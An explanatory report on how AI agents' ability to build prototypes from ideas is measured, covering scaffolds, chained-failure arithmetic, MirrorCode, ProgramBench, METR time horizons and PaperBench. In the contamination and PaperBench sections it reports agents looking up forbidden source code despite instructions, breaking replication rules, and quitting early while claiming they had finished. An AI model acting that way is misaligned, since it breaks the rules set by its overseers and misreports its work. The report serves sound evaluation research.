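# Can AI agents turn a new research or engineering idea into a working prototype on their own? The evidence and how it is measured

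## What is being tested and how such tests are built

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools to do things like write files, run commands in a terminal and search the web, continuing until it stops or its budget runs out. Agents now write, run and repair code for hours or days without help. It is a separate question whether they can turn a new idea into a working prototype on their own. A prototype here means a first version that runs and shows whether the idea works. The answer matters to anyone who builds software or does experiments, especially in AI research, where leading companies already use their best models to help build better ones, as Toner, Beers and colleagues reported in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) after a workshop with researchers and policy experts.

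Tests of whether AI agents can turn ideas into working prototypes differ widely in what they give the agent and how they judge its work, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it. Some tests give the agent a complete description of a program and use software to check the agent's copy of it. Others give it a research question and have specialists review the paper it writes.

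### The agent and its scaffold

A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (some developers say "harness"), supplies tools, memory and instructions, and sometimes subagents, which are further model instances that take on part of the job. The model writes an action, such as a command to start a training program. The scaffold executes the command and adds the result, such as an accuracy figure or a crash message, to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The model can try again after an error without any special mechanism, because the error message is part of its next input.

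Scaffolds differ a lot. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built one for coding sessions of several hours that uses three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that checks it. Written notes carry the state of the work from one session to the next. Anthropic found that such design choices greatly affect long runs, and its testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, therefore treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the model and scaffold together. Either can cause a bad result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated one of their experiments with a different model, using the scaffold built by that model's developer, to find out whether their first scaffold was to blame.

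### One idea in six stages

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into 100 species. During training, a loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the training program adjusts the classifier to reduce the total. The usual penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the species on the label. The penalty is 0.7 at $p = 0.5$ and 6.9 at $p = 0.001$. When a label is wrong and the classifier is rightly confident in another species, the penalty is about ten times that for a photograph it merely finds hard, so training pushes the classifier to reproduce the labelling mistakes.

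Choosing the idea means noticing that a single photograph can dominate training and proposing a remedy, such as capping the penalty at 2. Planning means designing an experiment to test whether the cap works. For example, one could deliberately corrupt a fifth of the training labels, train the same classifier with and without the cap from five random starts each, and compare accuracy on correctly labelled test photographs. Coding means writing the programs to carry out the plan. Running means completing the training jobs on the available hardware within the time and money allowed.

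Debugging comes next, and in this example the cap causes the problem. An untrained classifier gives each of the 100 species a probability of about 0.01, for a penalty of 4.6. The cap lowers this to 2 for every photograph, so small adjustments to the classifier don't change the loss and training never starts. The program prints the same loss for hours without crashing. One fix is to train with the ordinary loss first and add the cap later.

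Suppose the capped version then wins by half a percentage point. The last stage, judging and reporting, requires determining whether that gap exceeds the spread between runs with different random starts, and whether the ordinary loss got as much tuning as the new one. A write-up that claims work the agent did not do, or results the logs do not support, is a false report.

Others divide the work differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, interviewed researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The researchers described six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They also separated building a prototype from speeding up an established system, two jobs that require different skills. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnosis of research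 runs, has a separate heading for agents checking their own work.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the most detailed division, splitting the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six categories. It is named after O\*NET, the US database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has inputs and outputs. For "Run", the input might be a benchmark with its infrastructure, and the output a set of final results. Some of the tasks, such as keeping a public service stable, are well outside prototyping.

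Epoch AI's staff also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. At 5, it completes the whole task with little or no human involvement. AI rated 4 on every task would still need a supervisor, so building a prototype alone requires a rating close to 5 at every stage. The ratings are the staff's subjective estimates, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a task list based on human workflows would miss AI systems that do research very differently.

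### Crashes, silent errors and dead ends

"Debugging" covers several abilities, and an agent may have one without the others. Local debugging means repairing a fault that produces a visible failure, such as a crash or a failed test. For example, if the capped loss receives a table of the wrong shape, the program stops and shows the line where it failed. A silent error lets the code run but makes its result wrong. The stalled training above is a mild case, since anyone who looks at the loss can see it. An error would be harder to notice if a script let some test photographs into the training set, because both versions of the classifier would look excellent and no error message would appear.

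*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tests how agents respond when their tools are deliberately made to fail in the middle of a task. Some tool calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. Others returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents noticed the explicit errors much more often than the wrong values. Kraishan scored noticing the fault, changing plan and recovering separately. This is useful because an agent that never saw the problem needs a different remedy from one that saw it but found no way round it.

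Project-level backtracking means giving up an approach that is not working and starting on a different one. In the bird example, the agent could drop the cap and write a program that finds and removes the mislabelled photographs. Kirgis and colleagues likewise distinguish local backtracking from changing the whole approach. An agent could fix every crash in the capped-loss code without considering whether the cap was a good idea.

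### What "novel" can mean

An idea may be new to the world, meaning that nobody has published it. It may be new to the model, meaning that people know it but it is absent from the training data and the model can't look it up during the test. Or it may only be missing from the starter solution, the working code that some tests give the agent. The capped loss could easily be new only in this last sense, since statisticians have limited the influence of outliers for decades. An agent that adds it to a plain training script has done useful engineering but has not necessarily invented anything.

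Some of these meanings are easier to test than others. Anyone can write starter code with something left out. Newness to the model is harder to test because of contamination, the presence of a task's answer in the training data or within the agent's reach during the test. Toner and colleagues point out that research environments cloned from real ones are either proprietary, so only the companies can use them, or public, so models may have trained on them. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using research questions from papers that were not yet public, so their agent could not look up the findings even with access to the open web. Those papers already had answers, however, so even this design does not require an idea that is new to the world. Judging whether an idea is new to the world takes a specialist or a thorough search of the literature, and even then people disagree about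 how much it must differ from known work. Epoch AI uses a looser standard for its collection of open mathematics problems. According to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), a problem qualifies if it has a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as a new idea.

### What the agent starts with

The most useful way to order the tests is by how much their designers give the agent, because that determines which stages each test covers.

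| What the agent gets | In the bird example | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| A full specification | The exact formula, data, training schedule and expected outputs | Code, run, debug |
| A paper | An article on the capped loss with its reported accuracy | Fill gaps in the plan, code, run, debug, compare with the article |
| A score to beat | A working classifier and an instruction to raise its accuracy | Choose ideas and carry them out; the score does most of the judging |
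| Only a question | "How should one train a classifier when labels are wrong?" | Everything except choosing the question |

Epoch AI's MirrorCode is near the top of this order because the agent has to write large software packages from scratch, though in a highly structured setting. Tests with a score to beat can require less creativity than they appear to, since an agent may get the same gain by adjusting the learning rate forty times as by inventing a loss function. Because tasks differ in how much improvement is available, some designers report a normalised score, which is the agent's gain over the starter solution divided by the reference solution's gain. If the starter classifier reaches 70% accuracy, the reference 80% and the agent 77%, the normalised score is 0.7.

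Further down the table, the tasks become what Toner and colleagues call "messy". Their specifications are vague, they depend heavily on context, they may involve other people or changing systems, and success is hard to measure. Existing tests include few messy tasks because clean ones are easier to specify and score.

### Scoring the result and counting the people

A verifier is a program that scores the output automatically, by running tests or by computing accuracy on photographs that the agent has not seen. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but as Anthropic points out, it is also brittle and can fail a valid solution whose form its programmer did not foresee. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "trains the ordinary loss for comparison" or "reports the spread between runs". It can be applied by a person or by a language model, which is then called a model grader. Model graders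 can assess open-ended work but can give different marks to the same output, and developers need to calibrate them against human experts. Specialists can catch flaws that nobody thought to include in a rubric, but they are slow and expensive, and they have preferences. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, the reviewers had spent months on the same question and knew that an AI had written the paper.

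Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, its write-up can describe a working prototype when the prototype doesn't work.

The score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. One success may be enough for a prototype if someone or something can tell which attempt succeeded.

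An intervention is any human action during a run that changes what the agent does or lets it continue. Telling the agent to drop the cap and restarting a frozen machine both count. An unassisted success is a task completed to standard without any intervention. Counting human help fairly is a separate difficulty.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each of the six stages succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole project succeeds with probability $0.9^6$, or 53%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning to give a model that takes $t$ steps, each with success probability $p$, an overall success probability of $p^t$. They assume that the success rate is constant, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself.

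Agents do correct themselves, so the calculation needs a second number. Let $p_i$ be the chance that stage $i$ goes right the first time and $r_i$ the chance that the agent catches and repairs a failure there before moving on. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{6} \bigl(p_i + (1-p_i)\,r_i\bigr).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and half of all failures repaired, each stage succeeds 95% of the time and the whole project succeeds 74% of the time. To raise the project's success rate to 90% with the same $p$, the agent would have to repair about five in six failures.

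It also matters where the repairs happen. If the agent repairs 90% of failures in coding, running and debugging, where faults tend to be easy to notice, but only 10% in choosing, planning and judging, the chance of completing all six stages hardly changes, at 73%. But the chance of an unrepaired failure is 3% across the three engineering stages and 25% across the other three. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows the effect of recovery, using an illustrative model with far more steps. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible. Raising the chance of recovery per step from zero to 25% increases the chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible error from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

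Repairs take time and money, and the stages are not independent, though all of the above assumes otherwise. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that when all the steps in a chain share one limit on retries, a longer chain leaves fewer retries for each step.

Dependence between stages can raise or lower the overall success rate. If six stages each succeed in 90% of runs, with no repairs, the overall rate can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 90% if the same runs fail at every stage, and 40% if a different 10% of runs fail at each stage. Failures probably overlap somewhat, because a hard project tends to be hard at several stages and the same model does the planning and the judging.

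Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and had them keep a running sum, then inserted wrong sums into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did on later turns. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

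Task length also hurts performance. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested two reasoning models on the same task at two lengths, and they did worse on the shared first steps when these were part of the longer version. The task was synthetic and small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a week of research. The result is still a reason for caution about measuring a stage by itself and using that figure in the formula.

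Multiplying the success rates of individual stages can give the exact success rate for the whole task if each rate is the chance that a stage succeeds given that all earlier stages succeeded. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that these conditional rates may differ from the rates measured when each stage runs alone from a prepared starting point.

Curves of success against task length across many tasks do not supply the missing rates either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord modeled a task as a long series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, with a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. He dropped the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls as the work proceeds.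 Zhao objects that the curve cannot show this, because it would bend the same way if each task had its own constant risk and some tasks were riskier than others. To find out how often an agent gets from idea to prototype, testers therefore have to run the whole chain many times and record where each run failed.

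## Rebuilding whole programs from a specification

An agent with a full specification only has to organise, write, run and debug the code, so tasks like this are a good way to test its engineering alone. MirrorCode, a demanding test that Epoch AI built with METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems), requires the agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch without seeing its source code.

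### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode starts from 25 command-line programs, which take typed commands and print text in reply. They include Unix utilities, bioinformatics and cryptography tools, and interpreters for programming languages. The agent can run any command on a copy of the program and see the output, but it can't read the program's code. It also gets the documentation and some example test inputs, which show how much of the program it has to cover. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code or download a library that does part of the job.

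The agent then writes its own version in a programming language the designers chose. As it works, it can call a tool that scores its code on the visible tests without ending the session. Runs can last for days, so when the record grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold condenses the older parts.

After the agent submits, a verifier runs every test and checks that the new program prints exactly what the original prints. A calendar utility that printed the right dates but added an extra space would fail. Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, and on average the agent never sees 34% of them. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, including the hidden ones.

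Epoch AI explains that several of these rules exist to block cheating. An agent that could see all the tests could store the right answers in a table instead of writing a general program. An agent could also submit a thin wrapper that forwards each command to the original program, so the verifier runs the submitted code in a separate environment where the original is missing. The designers also instructed an agent to get a high score by cheating, and no attempt succeeded with the current scaffold.

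The visible tests also help the agent find bugs. If the rebuilt program sorts names in the wrong order, it doesn't crash, so an agent working without tests might never notice. A failed test makes the error visible, and in Kraishan's experiments agents noticed visible failures far more often than silent errors.

### What agents have rebuilt

The best-known case is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast.

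The best versions of the rebuilt gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a niche command for changing date annotations. Under MirrorCode's strict rule that is a failure, although the program would serve well as a prototype.

Of the benchmark's 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%, according to results quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). No run reached 99% on the remaining four. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

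Those counts use the best of many attempts. Average solve rates at launch were lower, at 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. These averages include small programs such as uuid, which every tested model rebuilt reliably. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All three models date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the best current rate is probably higher than 56%.

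Accounts of the largest programs conflict. The results Clark quotes include a successful rebuild of pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, while The Decoder reported that no model solved any program in the benchmark's large category. Both could be right if the rebuilt pkl, like gotree, fell just short of a perfect score. Line counts are also a rough guide to difficulty. One target, qsv_select, is listed at 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders the columns of a table.

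The title of The Decoder's article refers to a single run on one of the largest tasks, in which the agent worked for 19 days without human intervention and spent $2,600. This is good evidence that an agent can keep going, but the length of the run doesn't show that it succeeded.

Epoch AI now keeps a harder leaderboard that uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents rebuild each one in Ada, which has much less code in models' training data, and in a second language, usually the widely used Go. An agent gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Scores under these rules are not comparable with the launch figures.

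### The same model on ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) looks like nearly the same test. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the FFmpeg video software, the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. Agents got a copy of each program that they could run but not read, along with its usage documentation, and were asked to write a replacement. None of the nine models tested fully solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%).

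| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| What the agent gets | Runnable copy, documentation, example tests | Runnable copy, usage documentation |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens, more for the largest programs | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Requirement for "solved" | Every test passes | Every test passes |
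| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Within a week of the paper, one of its lead authors announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task for the first time. It did so at two different settings for how long the model reasons, once in C and once in Python (Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*). One program in 200 is still far below 56%, and the gap needs explaining.

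Program size partly explains why agents failed. FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter are enormous, and the largest ProgramBench target has 2.7 million lines. But agents also failed on small programs. The median target has about 8,600 lines, roughly half the size of gotree, and the smallest has 212.

The requirement to pass every test also contributes to the low ProgramBench scores, since a typical task has 770 tests. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 only 0.04% of the time. At 99.9% per test, the chance rises to 46%. The true penalty is milder because real tests are not independent, and one misunderstood option can make twenty of them fail together. Even so, an agent whose programs mostly work can score zero. But MirrorCode has the same all-or-nothing rule, so the rule alone can't explain why results on the two benchmarks differ.

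The two benchmarks differ in how much an agent can learn about the tests before it submits. In MirrorCode it can run its program on about two thirds of them, find the 0.1% that fail and correct the program. In ProgramBench it sees none, so it has to work out which behaviours matter and when the program is finished. The information it needs is available in principle. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation, and the agent can run any command on the original program to see the right output, though it has to think of the command first. They compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen in each case. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 such tasks, also treats the documentation as only part of the specification and leaves the agent to discover the rest by experiment.

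An experiment with teams of agents supports this explanation. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) varied which stage of ProgramBench tasks a lead agent delegated to workers. Workers helped most when they explored the original program before anyone had written code. A lead that delegated only this exploration and planning, then wrote and checked the program itself, scored as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the file layout, empty functions and unit tests, workers were instead most useful for writing code. So working out what to build limits the agent when the specification is thin, and building it becomes the limit as the specification gets more detailed.

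Budget is the remaining difference. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on a ProgramBench task, compared with $251 for gotree. ProgramBench's time and step limits rarely explain the lower spending, because agents submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one go, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. These agents stopped because they judged the work finished or good enough, whereas an agent that can see a list of failed tests has an obvious reason to continue.

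The visible tests are therefore the most likely main cause of the gap, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. Running MirrorCode with all its tests hidden would nearly settle the question.

### What goes wrong in larger programs

The same ProgramBench programs tended to be difficult for every model. Models scored highest on simple command-line tools such as fzf and gron, and lowest on systems with many interacting parts. The programs that agents wrote also differed from the originals in length and structure. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The four models that Yang and colleagues examined most closely wrote between 10% and 29% as many functions as the human developers, and their functions were longer.

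Some of that brevity must come from missing features, because a solution could fail a quarter of the tests and still be included in the comparison. The rest is harder to judge. Many programmers start with one long file, which may be adequate for a prototype but becomes a problem when somebody has to extend the program. Neither benchmark requires that. ProgramBench also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a replacement could pass while running many times slower than the original.

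Adding more agents has not removed the difficulty. In experiments by Samway and colleagues, teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much, and they gained most on the easy tasks. Adding workers beyond four brought little improvement, because they split the code into more files that the lead agent had to fit together. Teams that gave the coding to workers using a cheaper model did worse than a single strong agent. When leads could keep working while their workers ran, some acted on partial reports or ended the task before the workers had finished.

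The successful rebuilds may also be less "large" than they seem. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced MirrorCode, objected that most of the targets are collections of separate functions with little architecture, so an agent can complete them in small, familiar pieces. This objection has some force for gotree, whose 40-odd commands are partly independent of each other. It is less convincing for an interpreter or a configuration language, where a mistake in the parser affects everything downstream. Epoch AI points out that without the source code, an agent can't translate piece by piece and has to devise a structure for the whole program. The results fit both observations reasonably well, since agents can devise a workable structure but do best on programs where structure matters least.

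### Could the agents be remembering the code?

The targets are open-source programs, and the models were probably trained on many of them, a problem known as contamination. Reproducing gotree from memory would be little evidence that an agent can build something new.

Designers can easily stop an agent from finding the code during the test by cutting off the internet, as both benchmarks did in their main tests. Yang and colleagues repeated ProgramBench with internet access for four models, telling them that cheating was forbidden. A panel of nine model graders flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, in most cases because the agent had looked up the source code. The graders disagreed on about half the tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the behaviour was plainly common.

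Evaluators cannot cut off a model's training data in the same way, so MirrorCode screened the target programs for signs that models had memorised them and reported the findings alongside the scores. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them, and it expects the same abilities to carry over to code that the models have never seen.

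That conclusion seems right, though the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. A model is more likely to have memorized famous programs, but those programs may also be harder to rebuild, which would hide any benefit from memorization. A program can also pass the screen even though the model learned something useful from it, such as how tools of that type usually store their data. It is hard to separate this kind of contamination from ordinary expertise, since a human engineer who had read the source of three similar tools would also work faster.

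In one ProgramBench experiment, Yang and colleagues tested for recitation by requiring agents to write in a different language from the original program's, which makes reciting the code useless. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by about four points for all three GPT models, and hardly moved for the rest. So recitation can't be the general explanation for the scores, though it may have helped the two Claude models, or they may just have been worse in the languages they switched to. Neither this check nor MirrorCode's use of Ada would detect an agent that remembered a program's design and translated it. But such an agent would presumably keep some of the original's layout, and the short, flat programs described above mostly don't.

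Vetto also argues that a model that has read a program can't necessarily reconstruct it from its behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is. This is only an analogy, and it would apply less to a well-known program whose name appears in the documentation.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

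A solve rate depends on which programs the designers chose, so 56% on one benchmark and 0% on another are hard to compare. METR's time horizon tries to provide a common scale by measuring the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is not how long the agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

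METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt each task under roughly the same conditions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that attempts of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. Where it lacks good human times it relies on estimates or on the times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write that curve is

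$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

The choice of 50% matters a great deal to anyone who wants a working prototype on the first attempt. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and $\beta = 0.7$, a value chosen for illustration, the curve predicts 80% success on 10-hour tasks but 99% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but it does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

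"Half the time" is an average across tasks near the horizon, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with that last group.

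The horizon has risen quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people 8 hours or longer. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

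METR then added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so one of the old sources of uncertainty remains.

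The method also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-analysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the horizon required less improvement in the AIs than it appeared to, but this objection does not apply to the later growth, through tasks of several hours.

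A horizon of one working week is shorter than gotree's 2 to 17 weeks, which an older model managed. The two figures are compatible because a horizon depends heavily on the type of task, and agents do unusually well with an exact specification and instant test results. METR also tries to exclude tasks that are easy to split into independent parts. It reasons that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and some of the work in gotree may be divisible in the same way.

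METR acknowledges that its tasks differ greatly from ordinary work because they are self-contained, well specified, and can be scored by software. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

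The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did poorly on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The decisions that come with the specification

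Designing a useful test requires deciding what the thing being tested should do. MirrorCode and ProgramBench remove that decision by giving the agent a program to copy, so it can answer any question about correct behaviour by running a command. Even the original's bugs count as correct if a test covers them. Suppose the bird classifier from earlier came with a full specification, including the cap of 2 on the penalty and the expected output of each training run. An agent that copied it faithfully would reproduce the stalled training and pass every test.

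Someone with a new idea has no finished program to consult. They have to decide which cases matter, notice when the idea itself is at fault, and choose what to give up when two requirements conflict. For programs of gotree's size, the rebuilding results strongly suggest that writing the code is no longer the main obstacle once those decisions are written down in a form that can be checked. But the 14 hours and $251 don't include the work gotree's developers had already done to decide what more than 40 commands should do and to write the manual.

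## Reproducing a published method from its paper

A research paper is closer to a new idea than a finished program is. It describes the method in a few pages of prose and equations and leaves out many of the choices made in the code, such as how to clean the data or when to stop training. An agent that gets only the paper has to fill in those details, write the program, run the experiments and compare its results with the published ones. Someone who turns a colleague's idea into a prototype does much the same work, so replication is a reasonable stand-in for prototyping. It is also easier to grade because the expected results are already published.

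Suppose the article on the capped loss mentions in passing that the bird classifier was "warmed up" with the ordinary loss. The agent has to work out that the warm-up keeps training from stalling, and how long it should last.

### PaperBench and its tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, all selected by the conference for talks or special mention. It excluded papers that needed several computers, closed models or new data from people. The agent receives the paper and clarifications from the paper's authors, so it doesn't have to fill every gap itself. It may use the web but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A search of the logs showed that 10 of 646 runs broke this rule, and those runs were given a score of zero.

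The agent must submit its code with a script that reruns the whole replication. The testers then run that script on a fresh machine, which lets them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. They allowed 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most submissions ran only a small part of the original experiments.

Each paper has its own rubric, which one of its authors helped to write. The rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. This divides into the individual contributions, and then into narrower requirements, down to single criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Each of these final criteria gets a pass or a fail. Every requirement has a weight relative to its neighbours, and each broader requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath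 it. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 final criteria in total, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper.

The criteria cover code, execution and results. For the capped loss, a code criterion might be that the program limits the penalty to 2, an execution criterion that both versions trained from five random starts, and a result criterion that the capped version had the higher accuracy. Suppose code carries 50% of the weight, execution 25% and results 25%. An agent that scores 80%, 40% and 0% on them gets

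$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

An agent can earn half the marks without reproducing a single result. Starace and colleagues chose this design deliberately. Replication means reproducing the results, but if only results counted, almost every agent would score zero and nobody could see progress.

### What agents and people scored

The first scores were low. The best agent in the main test, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 got 13.2%. Most models often stopped early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues took away the option to stop and told the agents to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%.

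| | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, made to continue | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The worked example is therefore plausible. The overall scores imply that code carries a little over half the weight on average, and that nearly all of o1's 24.4% came from code that a grader had read and approved.

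The human scores came from eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning and who could use AI assistants. They made three attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, they scored 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but gained little after its first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. Even so, the people matched few of the published results. A perfect score may be impossible, since Starace and colleagues found that the original authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs.

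Alibaba has since published a much higher score of 93 for its Qwen3.8-Max model, the best in the company's comparison, according to The Decoder. Models have improved a great deal since the first tests, but a jump that large may have other causes too.

One possible cause is that Alibaba used Code-Dev, a cheaper variant of PaperBench that skips execution and grades only the code criteria. If so, its 93 should be compared with the 43.4% that o1 scored on Code-Dev, not the 24.4% it scored on the full test. Code-Dev is a poor substitute for the full test because o1's scores on the two correlated only weakly (0.48).

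Contamination may also have raised the score. The original code for almost all 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might have learned it.

Better evidence on current models comes from outside machine learning. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) has 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, each based on one key experiment in a published paper. The agent gets a written statement of what to reproduce and which outputs to deliver, and it has to use the field's own simulation software. The ten agents tested, including ones built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had average rubric scores between 28% and 59%. But the best agent passed the 90% mark that counts as a full reproduction on 13 tasks, and on 71 tasks, no agent did. Agents often built and ran much of the simulation but did not show that its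 output supported the paper's claim.

### Taking the original code away

Replicating from a paper alone combines several difficulties, so it helps to vary how much of the original code the agent gets. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They took the code for four papers that other researchers had already replicated, chose 85 functions that the experiments depended on, and deleted the contents of one to five at a time. The agent received the incomplete code, the command that runs the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. To pass, it had to fill in the functions and report results within 5% of those from the original code.

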